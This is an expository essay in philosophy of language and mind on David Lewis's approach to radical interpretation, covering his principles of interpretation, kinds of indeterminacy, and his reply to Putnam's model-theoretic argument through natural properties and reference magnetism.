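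This is close to Grandy's principle of humanity, but Lewis spells out the idea of putting oneself in another's place. He wrote "roughly" because upbringing can also change a person's inductive method and basic values. Karl may have learned to beware of hasty generalisation, for example, or to like raw eel. Common sense does not predict such effects exactly, so Lewis left them out and advised against applying the principle too strictly.

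The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. In Lewis's decision-theoretic terms, the way Karl chooses to behave at a given time should have at least as high an expected utility as any other way he could behave then. Lewis used "behaviour" to mean bodily movement. The movement of Karl's fingers along a certain path counts as behaviour in this sense, but his signing a cheque does not, because that description already attributes an intention to him.

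Suppose Karl's arm goes up as a bus approaches. Raising it has a utility of −1 for him, and the bus stopping has a utility of 10 if he wants to board and −10 if he wants it to drive on. If he thinks raised arms stop buses, his credence that this one will stop is 0.9 with his arm up and 0.2 with it down. If he thinks raised arms send buses on their way, these two credences are swapped.

| What Ao says about Karl | Arm up | Arm down |
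|---|---|---|
| Wants to board, thinks raised arms stop buses | 8 | 2 |
| Wants the bus to drive on, thinks raised arms stop buses | −10 | −2 |
| Wants the bus to drive on, thinks raised arms send buses on | −3 | −9 |

The Rationalization Principle excludes the second interpretation but not the third, which reverses both Karl's beliefs and desires. Charity excludes the third if Karl has spent years watching buses stop for people with their arms up. Charity also has to exclude an interpretation on which Karl is indifferent to everything. The Rationalization Principle allows that interpretation because all his options tie, so whatever he does has the highest expected utility.

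### The four principles about language

The Principle of Truthfulness connects Karl's attitudes with his meanings. Lewis had argued elsewhere that people use a language when they share a convention of speaking truthfully in it. If "Ionlay!" is true under M when a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid shouting it unless there is a lion, and should believe that there is one when he hears it. He should also believe that the people he talks with have the same desire and react in the same way, and that they expect all this of him, or at least don't expect otherwise.

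Generativity concerns only M, which must assign truth conditions to all of Karl's sentences by a finite set of rules, preferably simple and uniform ones. This counts against an M on which Karl's word for "and" means *and* in sentences of up to fifty words and *or* in longer ones, even if Karl never utters a sentence that long. Lewis suggested a truth theory of Davidson's kind as one possible format for M.

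According to the Manifestation Principle, the sentences Karl could be brought to utter should normally express his firm beliefs. If he would say "Ionlay!" when asked what is in the grass, Ak should normally include the belief that this sentence expresses. The principle does not apply when he has a reason to deceive according to Ao, as he might if he were selling the field. Lewis suspected there was a similar principle for desires but did not see how to state it.

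The Triangle Principle requires Ao, Ak and M to agree. If, under M, "ownsnay isyay itewhay" is true if and only if snow is white, and Ao assigns Karl a credence of 0.99 that snow is white, then Ak must assign him the same credence in what the Pig Latin sentence expresses.

### Attitudes before language

Lewis compared three ways of using the six principles. In the first, which he based on Davidson, we begin with a charitable guess at Karl's beliefs and use the Manifestation Principle to work out which of his own sentences he believes. Then we adjust his beliefs and his meanings together, balancing charity against a simple grammar. Finally, we choose desires that make sense of his behaviour, and if the result changes our view of when he has reason to deceive, we repeat the process.

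Lewis doubted that this method was adequate. It makes no use of Truthfulness, so it leaves out the social practice of language. It also uses Karl's behaviour to constrain his desires but not his beliefs. Lewis suggested that Davidson's problem might be badly indeterminate taken by itself, even if the full problem has a fairly determinate solution.

The method he favoured runs in nearly the opposite order:

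1. Use Charity and Rationalization to work out all of Karl's beliefs and desires (Ao) from his evidence and behaviour. Treat his speech as just more behaviour to be explained.
2. Use Truthfulness and Generativity to work out what his sentences mean (M) from his attitudes towards speaking and listening.
3. Use the Triangle Principle to express his beliefs and desires in his own language (Ak).

The Manifestation Principle should then hold automatically.

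This order helps with Davidson's example of a speaker who calls an emerald blue, where either her belief about the stone or her meaning for "blue" is odd. Lewis can first ask what she believes about the stone, without considering the word. If light from the emerald affects her eyes as it affects ours, and she would sort the stone with grass and not with the sky, then Charity and Rationalization both support interpreting her as believing it is green. Whether her word "blue" means green or she has picked the wrong word depends on the conventions of the people she talks with. Davidson could still point to a stone so close to the border between the colours that her sorting doesn't settle the matter, but the range of doubtful cases is much smaller.

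The order works only if P can settle beliefs that show up mainly in speech. Karl's nonverbal behaviour won't show whether he believes there are infinitely many prime numbers or finitely many. To find out, we have to explain why he makes certain sounds to certain people, partly by what he expects them to conclude, so the first step already involves much of what the second is meant to deliver. Lewis's fallback was his third method, which he called a "holistic non-method", of solving for everything at once. He thought needing it would be no great defeat, since the facts about Karl do not depend on the order in which anyone works them out. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, quotes him as still preferring, ten years later, to "start with the attitudes and go on to language".

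### Three ways to be indeterminate

At the end of the paper Lewis separated three kinds of indeterminacy, and he accepted two of them.

One concerns the parts of sentences. Quine's examples had convinced Lewis that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle how to divide the sentences up or what their words mean, unless some principle besides Generativity helps. Schwarz explains in *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints* why Truthfulness cannot help. If two languages give every sentence the same truth conditions but differ in what the words refer to, people who are truthful in one are also truthful in the other. So the theory on which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome satisfies Truthfulness just as well as the ordinary theory does.

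Schwarz doubts that this does much harm. "Kripke" obviously denotes Kripke and not a cat, in the everyday sense of "denotes". But if the best systematic grammar paired the name with a cat, or with some mathematical function, we would only have to conclude that this pairing is not what we ordinarily mean by denoting.

Indeterminacy can also arise because no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly. Lewis mentioned the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Suppose a rich man steals pens and throws them away. Rationalization favours attributing to him a strong desire to take pens, but Charity counts against attributing a desire we can make so little sense of. Different ways of balancing the two principles give different interpretations, and there may be no fact about which balance is right.

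The remaining possibility is that two interpretations satisfy every principle perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes or wants, or about when his sentences are true. Lewis wrote that nobody had given a convincing example of this, and that no proof could convince him of it. His answer to anyone who proved that the constraints found so far could permit two perfect solutions, differing in more than how they treat the parts of sentences, was that "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints".

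### Argument, rule or refusal

Suppose somebody proves that the six principles allow two perfect interpretations of Karl, one on which he believes that the well is poisoned and one on which he doesn't. Then either there is no fact about whether he believes it, or the list of principles is incomplete. The proof is consistent with both conclusions, but Lewis would always draw the second because he found the first far less credible.

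Lewis gave no argument for his credo. He described everything before it as neutral between optimism and pessimism, and his minimal materialism allows some questions about Karl to have no answer. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, describes the claim that a perfect interpretation is unique as a conjecture that Lewis never proved, with the caveat that if the claim were false, that would only show that some constraint was missing.

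The credo works better as a rule about what to do next, as a gap in the 1974 paper shows. Elliott points out that the Rationalization Principle, as Lewis stated it there, concerns only what Karl actually does. Suppose that Karl is afraid of clowns but no circus ever comes to his town. Rationalization doesn't settle whether he has the fear, because he never meets a clown. Charity allows some variation in people's likes and dislikes, so it may permit interpretations both with and without the fear. Yet Karl would run from a red nose and silly shoes, and few people would doubt that this bears on whether he is afraid of clowns. The missing constraint is that an interpretation must also make sense of what Karl would do if he had different evidence. Lewis stated this constraint a few years later, and P already contained the facts needed to apply it.

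Success of this kind isn't guaranteed. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by positing an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune. He later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but that planet did not exist, and only Einstein's new theory of gravity accounted for the orbit. Looking for a planet was reasonable in both cases, and Lewis's rule is reasonable in the same way. Lewis also allowed for an outcome like Mercury's, since he thought it more likely that we had misconceived the whole problem than that two perfect interpretations could conflict.

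A rule of this kind is a mere refusal to be persuaded if nothing could count against it. Lewis said that no proof would move him, but he did not say the same about examples. A convincing example would have to describe someone's whole life, give two perfect interpretations of it, and leave us with no inclination to think either was mistaken. Neither Quine nor Davidson supplied one, and Davidson's emerald example needs a lot of added background before its two readings are equally good.

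A proof could also count against the credo if a second proof showed that the list of constraints was complete, because there would then be no missing constraint to look for. But the list can be proved complete only if there is some limit on what can go on it. Without a limit, anyone could save the credo by adding a new constraint to break any tie.

### What a new constraint must be

According to Lewis, the principles constrain interpretation because they define belief, desire and meaning. Everybody shares these concepts, so everybody must also share the theory that defines them. The principles therefore cannot draw on scientific findings that go beyond common sense, because a principle based on such findings would define something else.

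This restricts the principles but not the facts they apply to. P includes everything about Karl's brain, and the principles may use those facts, but no discovery in neuroscience can add a principle. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis applied this test to the idea that people think in sentences of an inner language. He argued that common sense includes no view on whether the mind represents the world in sentences or in something more like a map, where no single piece corresponds to one belief. A constraint that required a separate inner sentence for each belief would therefore fail this test, even if psychologists proved that such sentences exist.

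A legitimate constraint may be unfamiliar or technical. Lewis regarded decision theory as a systematic statement of what everyone already accepts about belief, desire and choice. By 1994 he was comparing our understanding of one another to our knowledge of grammar. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", although few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. Lewis therefore withdrew his earlier suggestion that one could find the principles just by collecting platitudes. Elliott quotes a 1973 letter in which Lewis proposed as a test that an ordinary person need not be able to state a principle, but should be able to recognise it as "something he believed all along" once someone explains it.

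Showing that a constraint removes a tie is therefore not enough to justify it. For example, we could break many ties by choosing whichever interpretation gives Karl more beliefs about cheese, but nobody would recognise this rule as part of what they had always understood by belief. Lewis later added a principle that we should not interpret people as having a basic craving for a saucer of mud. This also breaks ties, and most people would agree with it as soon as they heard it. His other well-known addition, a preference for contents built from natural properties (those that mark real similarities among things), is harder to judge.

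One weakness of the test is that someone already sure that a constraint is missing has a motive to "recognise" the first one that would break the tie. A stricter test would require independent support for the principle from how people predict and explain each other's behaviour when interpretations are not tied. The constraint about clowns passes this test easily, because we often explain people's behaviour by what they would have done in other circumstances.

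### Near-enough rationality

The credo concerns perfect solutions, and it isn't obvious that any human being has one. If the principles demand ideal rationality, every actual person falls short of them. The credo would then apply to no actual person, and all the indeterminacy in actual people would come from compromise, which Lewis accepted.

Elliott argues that Lewis never demanded ideal rationality, although many readers think he took the correct interpretation to be the one that makes Karl as rational as possible. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis wrote that human rationality is very imperfect and that ordinary people know this. They credit one another with a "modicum" of rationality in what they do, believe and want, and the best interpretation of Karl is the one that best fits this shared, undemanding picture.

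In *Delusions and Madmen*, Smithies, Lennon and Samuels describe a well-known experiment that shows the difference. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and social justice. Most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An interpreter who had to interpret people as being as rational as possible would look for a reading that removes the error, perhaps that they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. On Elliott's account, an interpreter can consider that reading but may also conclude that people made a familiar kind of mistake.

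The wording of the 1974 paper only partly supports this interpretation. Lewis asked for beliefs that were "coherent enough" and for conformity that was "more or less" exact, but his Rationalization Principle still required Karl to do whatever had the highest expected utility. Elliott grants that this is one of very few places where Lewis used such a model without saying that it was an idealisation. The case for near-enough rationality rests mainly on Lewis's later papers and letters.

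If Elliott is right, ordinary people can satisfy the principles fully and the credo applies to them after all. But the lower standard also makes it easier for conflicting interpretations to tie. Suppose the principles allow small departures from what the evidence supports, and Karl's evidence supports a credence of 0.7 in rain. An interpretation that gives him 0.69 may then satisfy them as fully as one that gives him 0.71. Lewis could reply that these interpretations don't really conflict, since he thought exact numbers for belief and desire were unrealistic. That reply works for differences this small, but it would not work if two interpretations met the lower standard and disagreed about whether Karl expects rain at all.

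### Karl and his kind

In a postscript in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) withdrew one feature of his original problem. He had asked for the best interpretation of Karl alone, but if Karl is human, the right interpretation also depends on other human beings.

His example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In this model, a certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17, because of what that state does. A machine with a manufacturing defect can still get into that state, but there the state lacks its usual effects. Looking at this machine alone, we would have no reason to think the state stored a number. We still say the number is in register 17, because that is what the state amounts to in calculators of this model. Similarly, Karl might believe he is a fool because he is in a state that plays the part of that belief in most people,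 though it doesn't in him.

The correction matters most for people whose behaviour reveals little. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis mentioned someone who is totally and incurably paralysed but has a rich mental life. If the Rationalization Principle were applied to that person alone, there would be almost no behaviour to rationalize.

We therefore need a scheme that assigns attitudes and meanings to every possible physical state of beings like Karl. Lewis held that the best scheme is the one that conforms best to the principles across all these individuals, including versions of them in circumstances that never arose, and that Karl has whatever attitudes this scheme assigns to him. This makes ties less likely, because when two interpretations fit one man's life equally well, one may still fit better than the other when we apply them to everyone who has been, or could have been, in the same state.

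Smithies and colleagues object that even this demands too much rationality. In the Capgras delusion, patients insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse, yet some live calmly with the supposed impostor. Smithies and colleagues think these patients still believe what they say, because they feel convinced of it. They then imagine a solitary Martian whose feelings of conviction are like ours but have no sensible connection with evidence, reasoning or action. There are no normal Martians to compare it with, so Lewis must deny that it has any beliefs, and they find that denial implausible.

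Smithies and colleagues agree that the Capgras patients are not counterexamples, because enough of their thinking remains rational. The case of the Martian depends on whether a feeling can be a conviction *that the well is poisoned* when neither its causes nor its effects have anything to do with wells or poison. Smithies and colleagues suggest that the character of the feeling might help to give it that content, perhaps together with causal links to the world, but they defer a theory of how. Until someone supplies one, there is no worked-out alternative to Lewis's principles as an account of what the Martian believes.

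In the same postscript Lewis said that if several schemes tied for best, or if none was better than another, and they gave Karl conflicting attitudes, then his attitudes would be indeterminate to the extent of the conflict. The same could happen if it were unclear which kind counted as Karl's, since he belongs to many, some broader than others. We could then credit him only with the attitudes that all the schemes assign or, more daringly, with every attitude that any of them assigns.

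The postscript is consistent with the credo, although it seems at first to give it up. Schemes can tie for best without being perfect, and Lewis had accepted indeterminacy between imperfect interpretations from the start. But the credo now applies to fewer cases. Nobody could expect a scheme that covers every human being, actual and possible, to fit all of them perfectly, so most ties will be between imperfect schemes, and Lewis did not insist that such ties meant a constraint was missing.

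## Putnam's argument and Lewis's appeal to natural properties, 1977–1984

Lewis wrote in 1974 that nobody had given a convincing example of two perfect interpretations that conflict. Three years later Hilary Putnam, Quine's colleague at Harvard, began publishing a general argument that we can make almost any consistent theory true by choosing suitable referents for its words. He held that nothing we observe or say could show such a choice to be wrong. Lewis replied in 1983 and 1984 with a new constraint on interpretation, a preference for natural properties.

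### Rearranging four objects

Suppose the world contains only Felix (a cat), Rex (a dog), the Moon and a teapot. Felix and Rex are furry, the Moon and the teapot are round, and Rex chases Felix. The language of this world has a name for each thing, including "Luna" for the Moon and "Pot" for the teapot.

A permutation replaces each object with an object from the same collection and never uses one twice. This one replaces Felix with the Moon, the Moon with the teapot, the teapot with Rex, and Rex with Felix. A rival interpretation applies it to names and predicates alike:

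| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | Felix | the Moon |
| "Luna" | the Moon | the teapot |
| "Pot" | the teapot | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Felix |
| "is furry" | Felix, Rex | the Moon, Felix |
| "is round" | the Moon, the teapot | the teapot, Rex |
| "chases" | Rex, then Felix | Felix, then the Moon |

"Felix is furry" is still true, because "is furry" now applies to the Moon. "Felix is round" is still false, because "is round" does not apply to the Moon. "Rex chases Felix" is still true, because "chases" now relates Felix to the Moon.

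The same holds for every other sentence. A predicate applies to an object on the ordinary interpretation if and only if it applies to that object's replacement on the permuted one, so no simple sentence changes its truth value. Nor do sentences built with "not", "and" or "or", since their truth values depend only on those of their parts. "Everything is furry" also keeps its truth value. The permutation uses each object exactly once, so the permuted predicate applies to all four objects if and only if the ordinary one does. Four objects can be arranged in 24 ways, so this language has 23 rivals to its ordinary interpretation, and a language with ten named objects would have 3,628,799.

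Davidson's theory on which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome uses a permutation of this kind. In *The price of inscrutability*, Williams (2007) gives an example that swaps only two things, a man called Billy and the Taj Mahal. He also proves that the method works for much richer languages, including those with words for possibility and necessity.

Lewis could accept all this because he had already granted that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle what their words refer to. Putnam's main argument is a more serious problem for him, since it involves reinterpreting words in a way that changes which sentences are true.

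### A theory that cannot be false

Someone in the four-object world believes a theory with three sentences: "Felix is round", "Rex is not round" and "Felix chases Rex". On the ordinary interpretation, only "Rex is not round" is true. But if "Felix" refers to Rex, "Rex" refers to Felix, and "is round" applies to Rex alone, all three sentences are true. No reinterpretation of this kind could make a theory true if it contradicts itself or implies that there are five things.

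Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, applied this reasoning to the whole of science:

1. Imagine an ideal theory, which agrees with everything anyone could observe and has every virtue that scientists look for, such as simplicity. It is consistent.
2. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent theory stated in standard logic has a model. A model is a collection of objects together with an assignment of referents on which all the theory's sentences are true. The objects may be numbers.
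3. If the world contains enough things, we can pair each object in the model with a different thing in the world. Let each word refer to the things paired with its referents in the model, and let "everything" cover only the paired things. As with the permutation, no sentence changes its truth value, so the ideal theory is true of things in the world.
4. We can do the pairing so that words for observable things and events still refer to those things and events. "Red" then applies to every observable thing that is red and to none that isn't.
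5. The resulting interpretation agrees with all observations and makes the ideal theory true. If correct interpretations need only do this, then it is a correct interpretation, and the ideal theory is true on it.

Realists of the kind Putnam opposed hold that even an ideal theory might be false, because the world may differ from what the best evidence suggests. If step 5 is right, an ideal theory cannot be false except, as Lewis pointed out, about how many things there are. It could, for example, describe a finite world as infinite. Lewis did not find this reassuring, since we normally think we can be wrong about much more than that.

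PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* notes that Putnam did not believe that reference is radically indeterminate. He took the indeterminacy to show that something was wrong with his opponents' realism. On his view, understanding a language consists in knowing how to verify its sentences, and nobody has to match words with a world beyond all verification. We can then reject an interpretation on which "cat" refers to dogs simply by saying that we do not intend "cat" to refer to dogs.

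### Causes and "more theory"

Many philosophers would say that step 5 leaves out causation. On a causal theory, "Felix" refers to Felix and not to the Moon because our uses of the name go back to dealings with Felix.

Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". Suppose we add the sentence "Felix causes our uses of the name 'Felix'". Someone who takes "Felix" to refer to the Moon can also reinterpret "causes" as a relation between the Moon and our uses of the name, so that the new sentence is true and "Felix" still refers to the Moon. According to Putnam, "causes" could rule this out only if it were already "glued to one definite relation with metaphysical glue".

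Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that this confuses a constraint with a sentence about it. If there is a causal constraint, a correct interpretation must assign referents that really stand in the right causal relations to our words. It isn't enough to make the sentence "referents stand in the right causal relations to words" true by reinterpreting "causal". Similarly, a football team of adults does not meet the requirement that players be under twelve by deciding that "twelve" refers to ninety. Michael Devitt had already made this reply on behalf of causal theories.

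Putnam could ask what fixes the reference of "causes" in Lewis's reply. If Lewis gives the same answer, he seems to beg the question, and if he gives a new one, Putnam can ask again. Lewis admitted that he could not win under these rules, but thought this didn't make his answer false. The words "causal relation" may refer to causal relations because of the very constraint they describe. This shows that Putnam has not excluded such a constraint, though it does not prove that one exists. His argument assumes that a constraint can operate only if we first succeed in stating it.

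Lewis traced this assumption to Putnam's remark that "we interpret our languages or nothing does". If only what we say and think made our words refer, any constraint on reference would be one more thing we say or think, and Putnam could reinterpret that too. Lewis concluded that we alone do not settle how our words get their referents.

### From one murderer to the whole vocabulary

Lewis also explained why step 5 can look plausible. If a detective says that one person, "Jack the Ripper", committed certain murders, the name refers to whoever committed them, because the detective already has words for murder, people and places. Names can also gain referents together, as when the detective suspects two killers, Jack the Ripper and Jill the Slasher, and describes what each did and how they were related.

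Lewis took Putnam's argument to refute the idea that descriptions are the *only* constraint on reference. He called the view that extends the method to every word at once, so that words refer to whatever makes our total theory true, global descriptivism. The detective's description could fail to pick anyone out, because there might be no such murderer. But when all the words are open to interpretation together, some interpretation will make almost any theory true.

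In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis called it a "Moorean fact" that our language has a fairly determinate interpretation, meaning that we have more reason to believe it than any premise of an argument against it. As in his credo, he concluded that some constraint was still missing.

### Some properties are more natural than others

Lewis did not think the missing constraint was causal, because he thought causes matter only in that our descriptions mention them. For example, someone may think of Felix as the cat whose miaowing woke them this morning. The causal connection is then part of a description, and Putnam's argument applies to descriptions. Lewis looked instead for a constraint on the things we refer to. He took up a suggestion that G. H. Merrill had offered to realists, though Merrill was not a realist himself.

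In a broad sense of "property", the members of any class share at least the property of belonging to that class. The four-object world has 2⁴ = 16 classes, one of which contains just Felix and the teapot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* quotes Lewis's complaint that properties in this sense "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well". Natural properties are the far fewer properties that make things really alike.

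According to Lewis, physicists discover the perfectly natural properties, which include mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the more briefly we can define them in terms of these. A definition of *cat* would be very long, but far shorter than that of a thoroughly miscellaneous class. Lewis ranked the class of silver things as more natural than the class of metal things, followed by green things, grue things (explained below) and miscellaneous collections.

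A more natural property is also more *eligible*, or better suited to be what a word refers to. Particular objects differ in eligibility too. Lewis compared his cat Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of matter, mostly air, that is always a few steps behind Bruce. He counted Bruce as more eligible because density and chemical composition change abruptly at Bruce's edges but not at the chunk's.

Lewis proposed that correct interpretations strike the best balance between giving our words eligible referents and making what we say true. The permuted language does badly on eligibility, since in it "is furry" applies to Felix and the Moon. If an interpretation has to use mostly eligible referents, it isn't guaranteed to make our theory true, so even an ideal theory might be false.

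The constraint does much less to resolve the indeterminacy in Quine's rabbit example. Lewis thought that undetached rabbit parts and brief stages of rabbits were only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. He didn't mind, because he expected some moderate indeterminacy to remain.

Putnam called this talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that anyone who takes physics at face value already accepts that some classes are elite, since physicists claim to have found the properties that matter most.

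### Why we do not believe that emeralds are grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the 1950s for a puzzle about evidence. On one version of his definition, a thing is grue if and only if it is either green and examined before 2100, or blue and not examined before 2100. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, those not examined before 2100 are blue.

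Suppose a miner has examined thousands of emeralds and says "All emeralds are green". An interpreter could take "green" to mean green and her belief to be that all emeralds are green, or take "green" to mean grue and her belief to be that all emeralds are grue. Both interpretations fit every emerald she has seen and every use she has made of the word.

Examining more emeralds will not help the miner decide whether all emeralds are green or all are grue. Suppose she started with a credence of 0.1 that all are green and 0.0001 that all are grue. Both hypotheses predict that each emerald she examines before 2100 will be green, so every green emerald raises both credences by the same factor, and their ratio stays at 1,000 to 1. A starting ratio of 1 to 1,000 would also have stayed the same. Her expectations about unexamined emeralds therefore depend on her starting credences, which reflect her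 inductive method.

Lewis's version of charity requires us to interpret the miner as sharing our inductive method. We have seen green emeralds and expect the rest to be green. A method that favours grue would have led us to expect blue ones, so we cannot attribute that method to her. Naturalness matters because it is reasonable to expect things to continue to be alike in natural ways.

The presumption in favour of natural contents can be overridden. Goodman's readers do think about grue, since they have read his definition. Lewis makes the same point about Saul Kripke's example of *quaddition*, an operation that gives the same results as addition unless either number is above some limit, in which case it gives 5. If a pupil has never worked with numbers above the limit, nothing they have done shows whether they intend to add or to quadd. Lewis answers that addition is the default interpretation,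 because adding is a way of going on doing the same thing. To intend to quadd, the pupil would have to think or say something that fits badly with an intention to add.

Lewis thought that charity needed natural properties because too many systems of belief and desire would explain the same behaviour, and he sketched some of the rivals. Schwarz doubts that many would remain once we also consider everyone who could have been in the same mental state, as Lewis came to think we should. Some of those possible people live after 2100. If they are astonished when a newly mined emerald is blue, the state they share with the miner is not a belief that emeralds are grue, since that belief would lead them to expect blue.

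### Words or thoughts?

On the most common reading of Lewis, naturalness directly affects what words mean, and a predicate means the most natural property that roughly fits how people use it. Philosophers call this view *reference magnetism* because it treats natural properties as if they attracted words. Lewis seems to state it clearly when he proposes that correct interpretations balance the eligibility of referents against the truth of sentences.

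Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, argues that Lewis needs no separate rule about words, because naturalness affects meaning less directly, through its effect on which beliefs are reasonable. Charity tells us to attribute reasonable beliefs to people, and these beliefs sustain the conventions that give sentences their truth conditions. If "green" meant grue in the miner's language, she would be asserting something without good evidence, and her hearers would be foolish to believe her. Since we have no reason to think them so irrational, they do not speak that language.

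Schwarz (2014), in *Against magnetism*, denies that Lewis ever held the common view. In an earlier draft, *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (2006), Schwarz pointed out that Lewis had worked out his theories of language and mind before he believed in natural properties, and changed them little afterwards. Lewis also warned in *Putnam's Paradox* that he was discussing language on Putnam's terms, and referred readers to *New Work* for the same problem about beliefs and desires.

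Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride disagree with Schwarz's reading of Lewis, on which naturalness affects words indirectly, by way of thoughts. They found letters in which Lewis seems to accept reference magnetism, including one from 2001 in which he wrote that determinate content "requires reference magnetism". In *Lewis on magnetism* (2019), Schwarz replies that Lewis could have written this even if he held the indirect view. Schwarz finds stronger evidence against his own reading in a 1993 footnote, where Lewis wrote that some things are by nature "more eligible than others to be referents or objects of thought". The footnote is hard to reconcile with the indirect reading, but that reading fits far more of what Lewis wrote about language.

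The two readings can give different meanings to a word. Schwarz imagines introducing the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. Being a member of the administration is a much more natural property than being either a member or the number 7. If naturalness directly helps determine what words mean, "poiu" might mean only members of the administration, and nobody would know. On the indirect reading this can't happen, because people who intend to call the number 7 "poiu", and expect others to do so, have a convention of using the word for 7.

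For an ordinary word like "green", the readings usually agree. Weatherson therefore recommends "use plus naturalness" as a rule of thumb for studying particular words when we already know roughly what the rest of the language means. He thinks it doesn't explain how a whole language gets its meaning.

### Numbers in the fridge

The rule fails most dramatically in a case from Williams's 2007 paper *Eligibility and Inscrutability*. Gödel's theorem lets us interpret everything people accept as a description of a mathematical structure. This interpretation could be very natural, because the parts of the structure may have short definitions, whereas any definition of *cat* or *fridge* in terms of mass and charge is enormously long. A balance of truth and naturalness could then favour a language in which "The beer is in the fridge" is about mathematics.

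Williams concludes that Lewis's answer to Putnam fails unless we accept many more fundamental properties than physicists recognise. Someone might hold that being a cat is natural in its own right, however long its definition. Williams (2010) considers a response called "macronaturalism" in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*. A response of this kind would let "cat" refer to cats, but it gives up Lewis's simple idea that naturalness depends on how far a property is from physics.

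Weatherson replies that the objection works only if naturalness acts directly on words. In his example, O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge", and Daniels, who wants a beer, walks to the fridge. If the sentence were about a mathematical structure, Daniels would have no reason to move. Michael Morreau suggested that the walk might itself be a reply to O'Leary in a complicated sign language. Weatherson responds with an example that took more effort. He and his family left Lower Manhattan with an infant when the mayor announced an evacuation before a hurricane. Nobody would go to that much trouble to make a mathematical remark, especially to a mayor who couldn't see it.

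The reply is convincing about words, but it assumes that Daniels wants beer and that Weatherson's family wanted to be safe. If somebody could reinterpret those desires too, the same problem would arise for thoughts.

Schwarz describes another wrong interpretation that might do best on both truth and naturalness. Suppose we are brains in vats, fed false experiences by a computer, and the world outside happens to contain natural things that fit our theory perfectly. An interpretation on which our words refer to those things would make everything we say true. Schwarz thinks it would still be a misinterpretation, because our words have nothing to do with them.

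### How much should naturalness count?

Lewis gave no rule for weighing naturalness against truth. Suppose people call herring, carp and whales "fish". If "fish" covers all sea and river animals of roughly that shape, then "Whales are fish" is true. If it covers only animals that resemble one another in anatomy and ancestry, the sentence is false, but the word has a more natural meaning. To choose between these meanings, we would need to know how much naturalness makes up for one widespread error, or for fifty. Williams lists this among the unresolved problems with Lewis's proposal. Lewis accepted that the balance was vague, and regarded the resulting indeterminacy as moderate.

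Schwarz suggests that we can often explain such cases without weighing anything. Perhaps speakers have always understood that a fish must resemble other fish in its biology. If so, those who called whales fish were mistaken by their own standards. No such standard applies to "bachelor", since nobody could discover by studying an unmarried man's anatomy that he isn't a bachelor.

If naturalness is part of charity, an interpreter also need not weigh it separately from what is reasonable to believe. The interpreter still has to balance Charity against Rationalization, which is an older difficulty.

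### Is the constraint ad hoc?

Williams worries that constraints like Lewis's may be "ad hoc monster-barring moves", additions whose only purpose is to exclude unwelcome interpretations. Schwarz objects similarly to using naturalness to choose between grammars that give every sentence the same truth conditions. He says we might as well stipulate that the correct grammar is the one whose words have the *second*-most natural meanings.

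Lewis's best defence is that he needed natural properties for other purposes, including his theory of laws of nature. On that theory, the laws are the regularities in the simplest and most informative system of truths. But if any predicate is allowed, any system, however complicated, can be reduced to the single axiom "Everything is F", where F applies to all and only the things in worlds where that system is true. Every system could then be made equally simple, so Lewis required the axioms to use words for perfectly natural properties.

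Weatherson offers a defence that doesn't depend on a theory of laws. We can define a word like "grue" for each colour, so unless some properties are better suited to prediction than others, the emeralds we have seen support the claim that the next one will be blue, red or purple as strongly as the claim that it will be green. We would then have no evidence about anything unobserved. So anyone who thinks we can learn from experience already needs to distinguish these properties from others, and charity applies that distinction to other people's beliefs.

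This supports preferring green to grue, but not the idea that naturalness comes from physics. Weatherson distinguishes the properties that make things fundamentally alike from those that are reasonable to use in prediction. Colours are excellent for prediction but unimportant in physics. The property of living in a world where all emeralds are green doesn't make things alike either, since everything in such a world has it. Weatherson thinks only suitability for prediction matters to interpretation.

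The distinction also matters for Lewis's own test, that people should recognise a new constraint as something they believed all along. They would surely agree that others don't expect unexamined emeralds to be blue. But Schwarz doubts that common sense includes the idea that fundamental physics is the final authority on what people believe. He suggests replacing the general principle with many particular ones, such as that people don't believe mushroom soup turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking.

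Lewis would not have let our interests determine which properties are natural. We are interested in a property by having beliefs and desires about it, and he thought we could not say what those were about until we had distinguished natural properties from the rest. For the same reason, he denied that it was a psychological discovery that people think mainly about natural properties. He thought a property's naturalness was part of what made it suitable as the content of a thought. Schwarz thinks Lewis dismissed the appeal to our own sense of naturalness too quickly.

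### McCarthy's Rigidity Condition

In 2002, Timothy McCarthy argued that the constraints suggested by Davidson and Lewis allow many incompatible interpretations of even a simple language, if they allow any at all. He found that words for possibility and necessity provide a limited remedy, and then added a different constraint, which he called the Rigidity Condition. He argued that this condition removes all distinctively Quinean indeterminacy of reference, at least for an idealised speaker or population.

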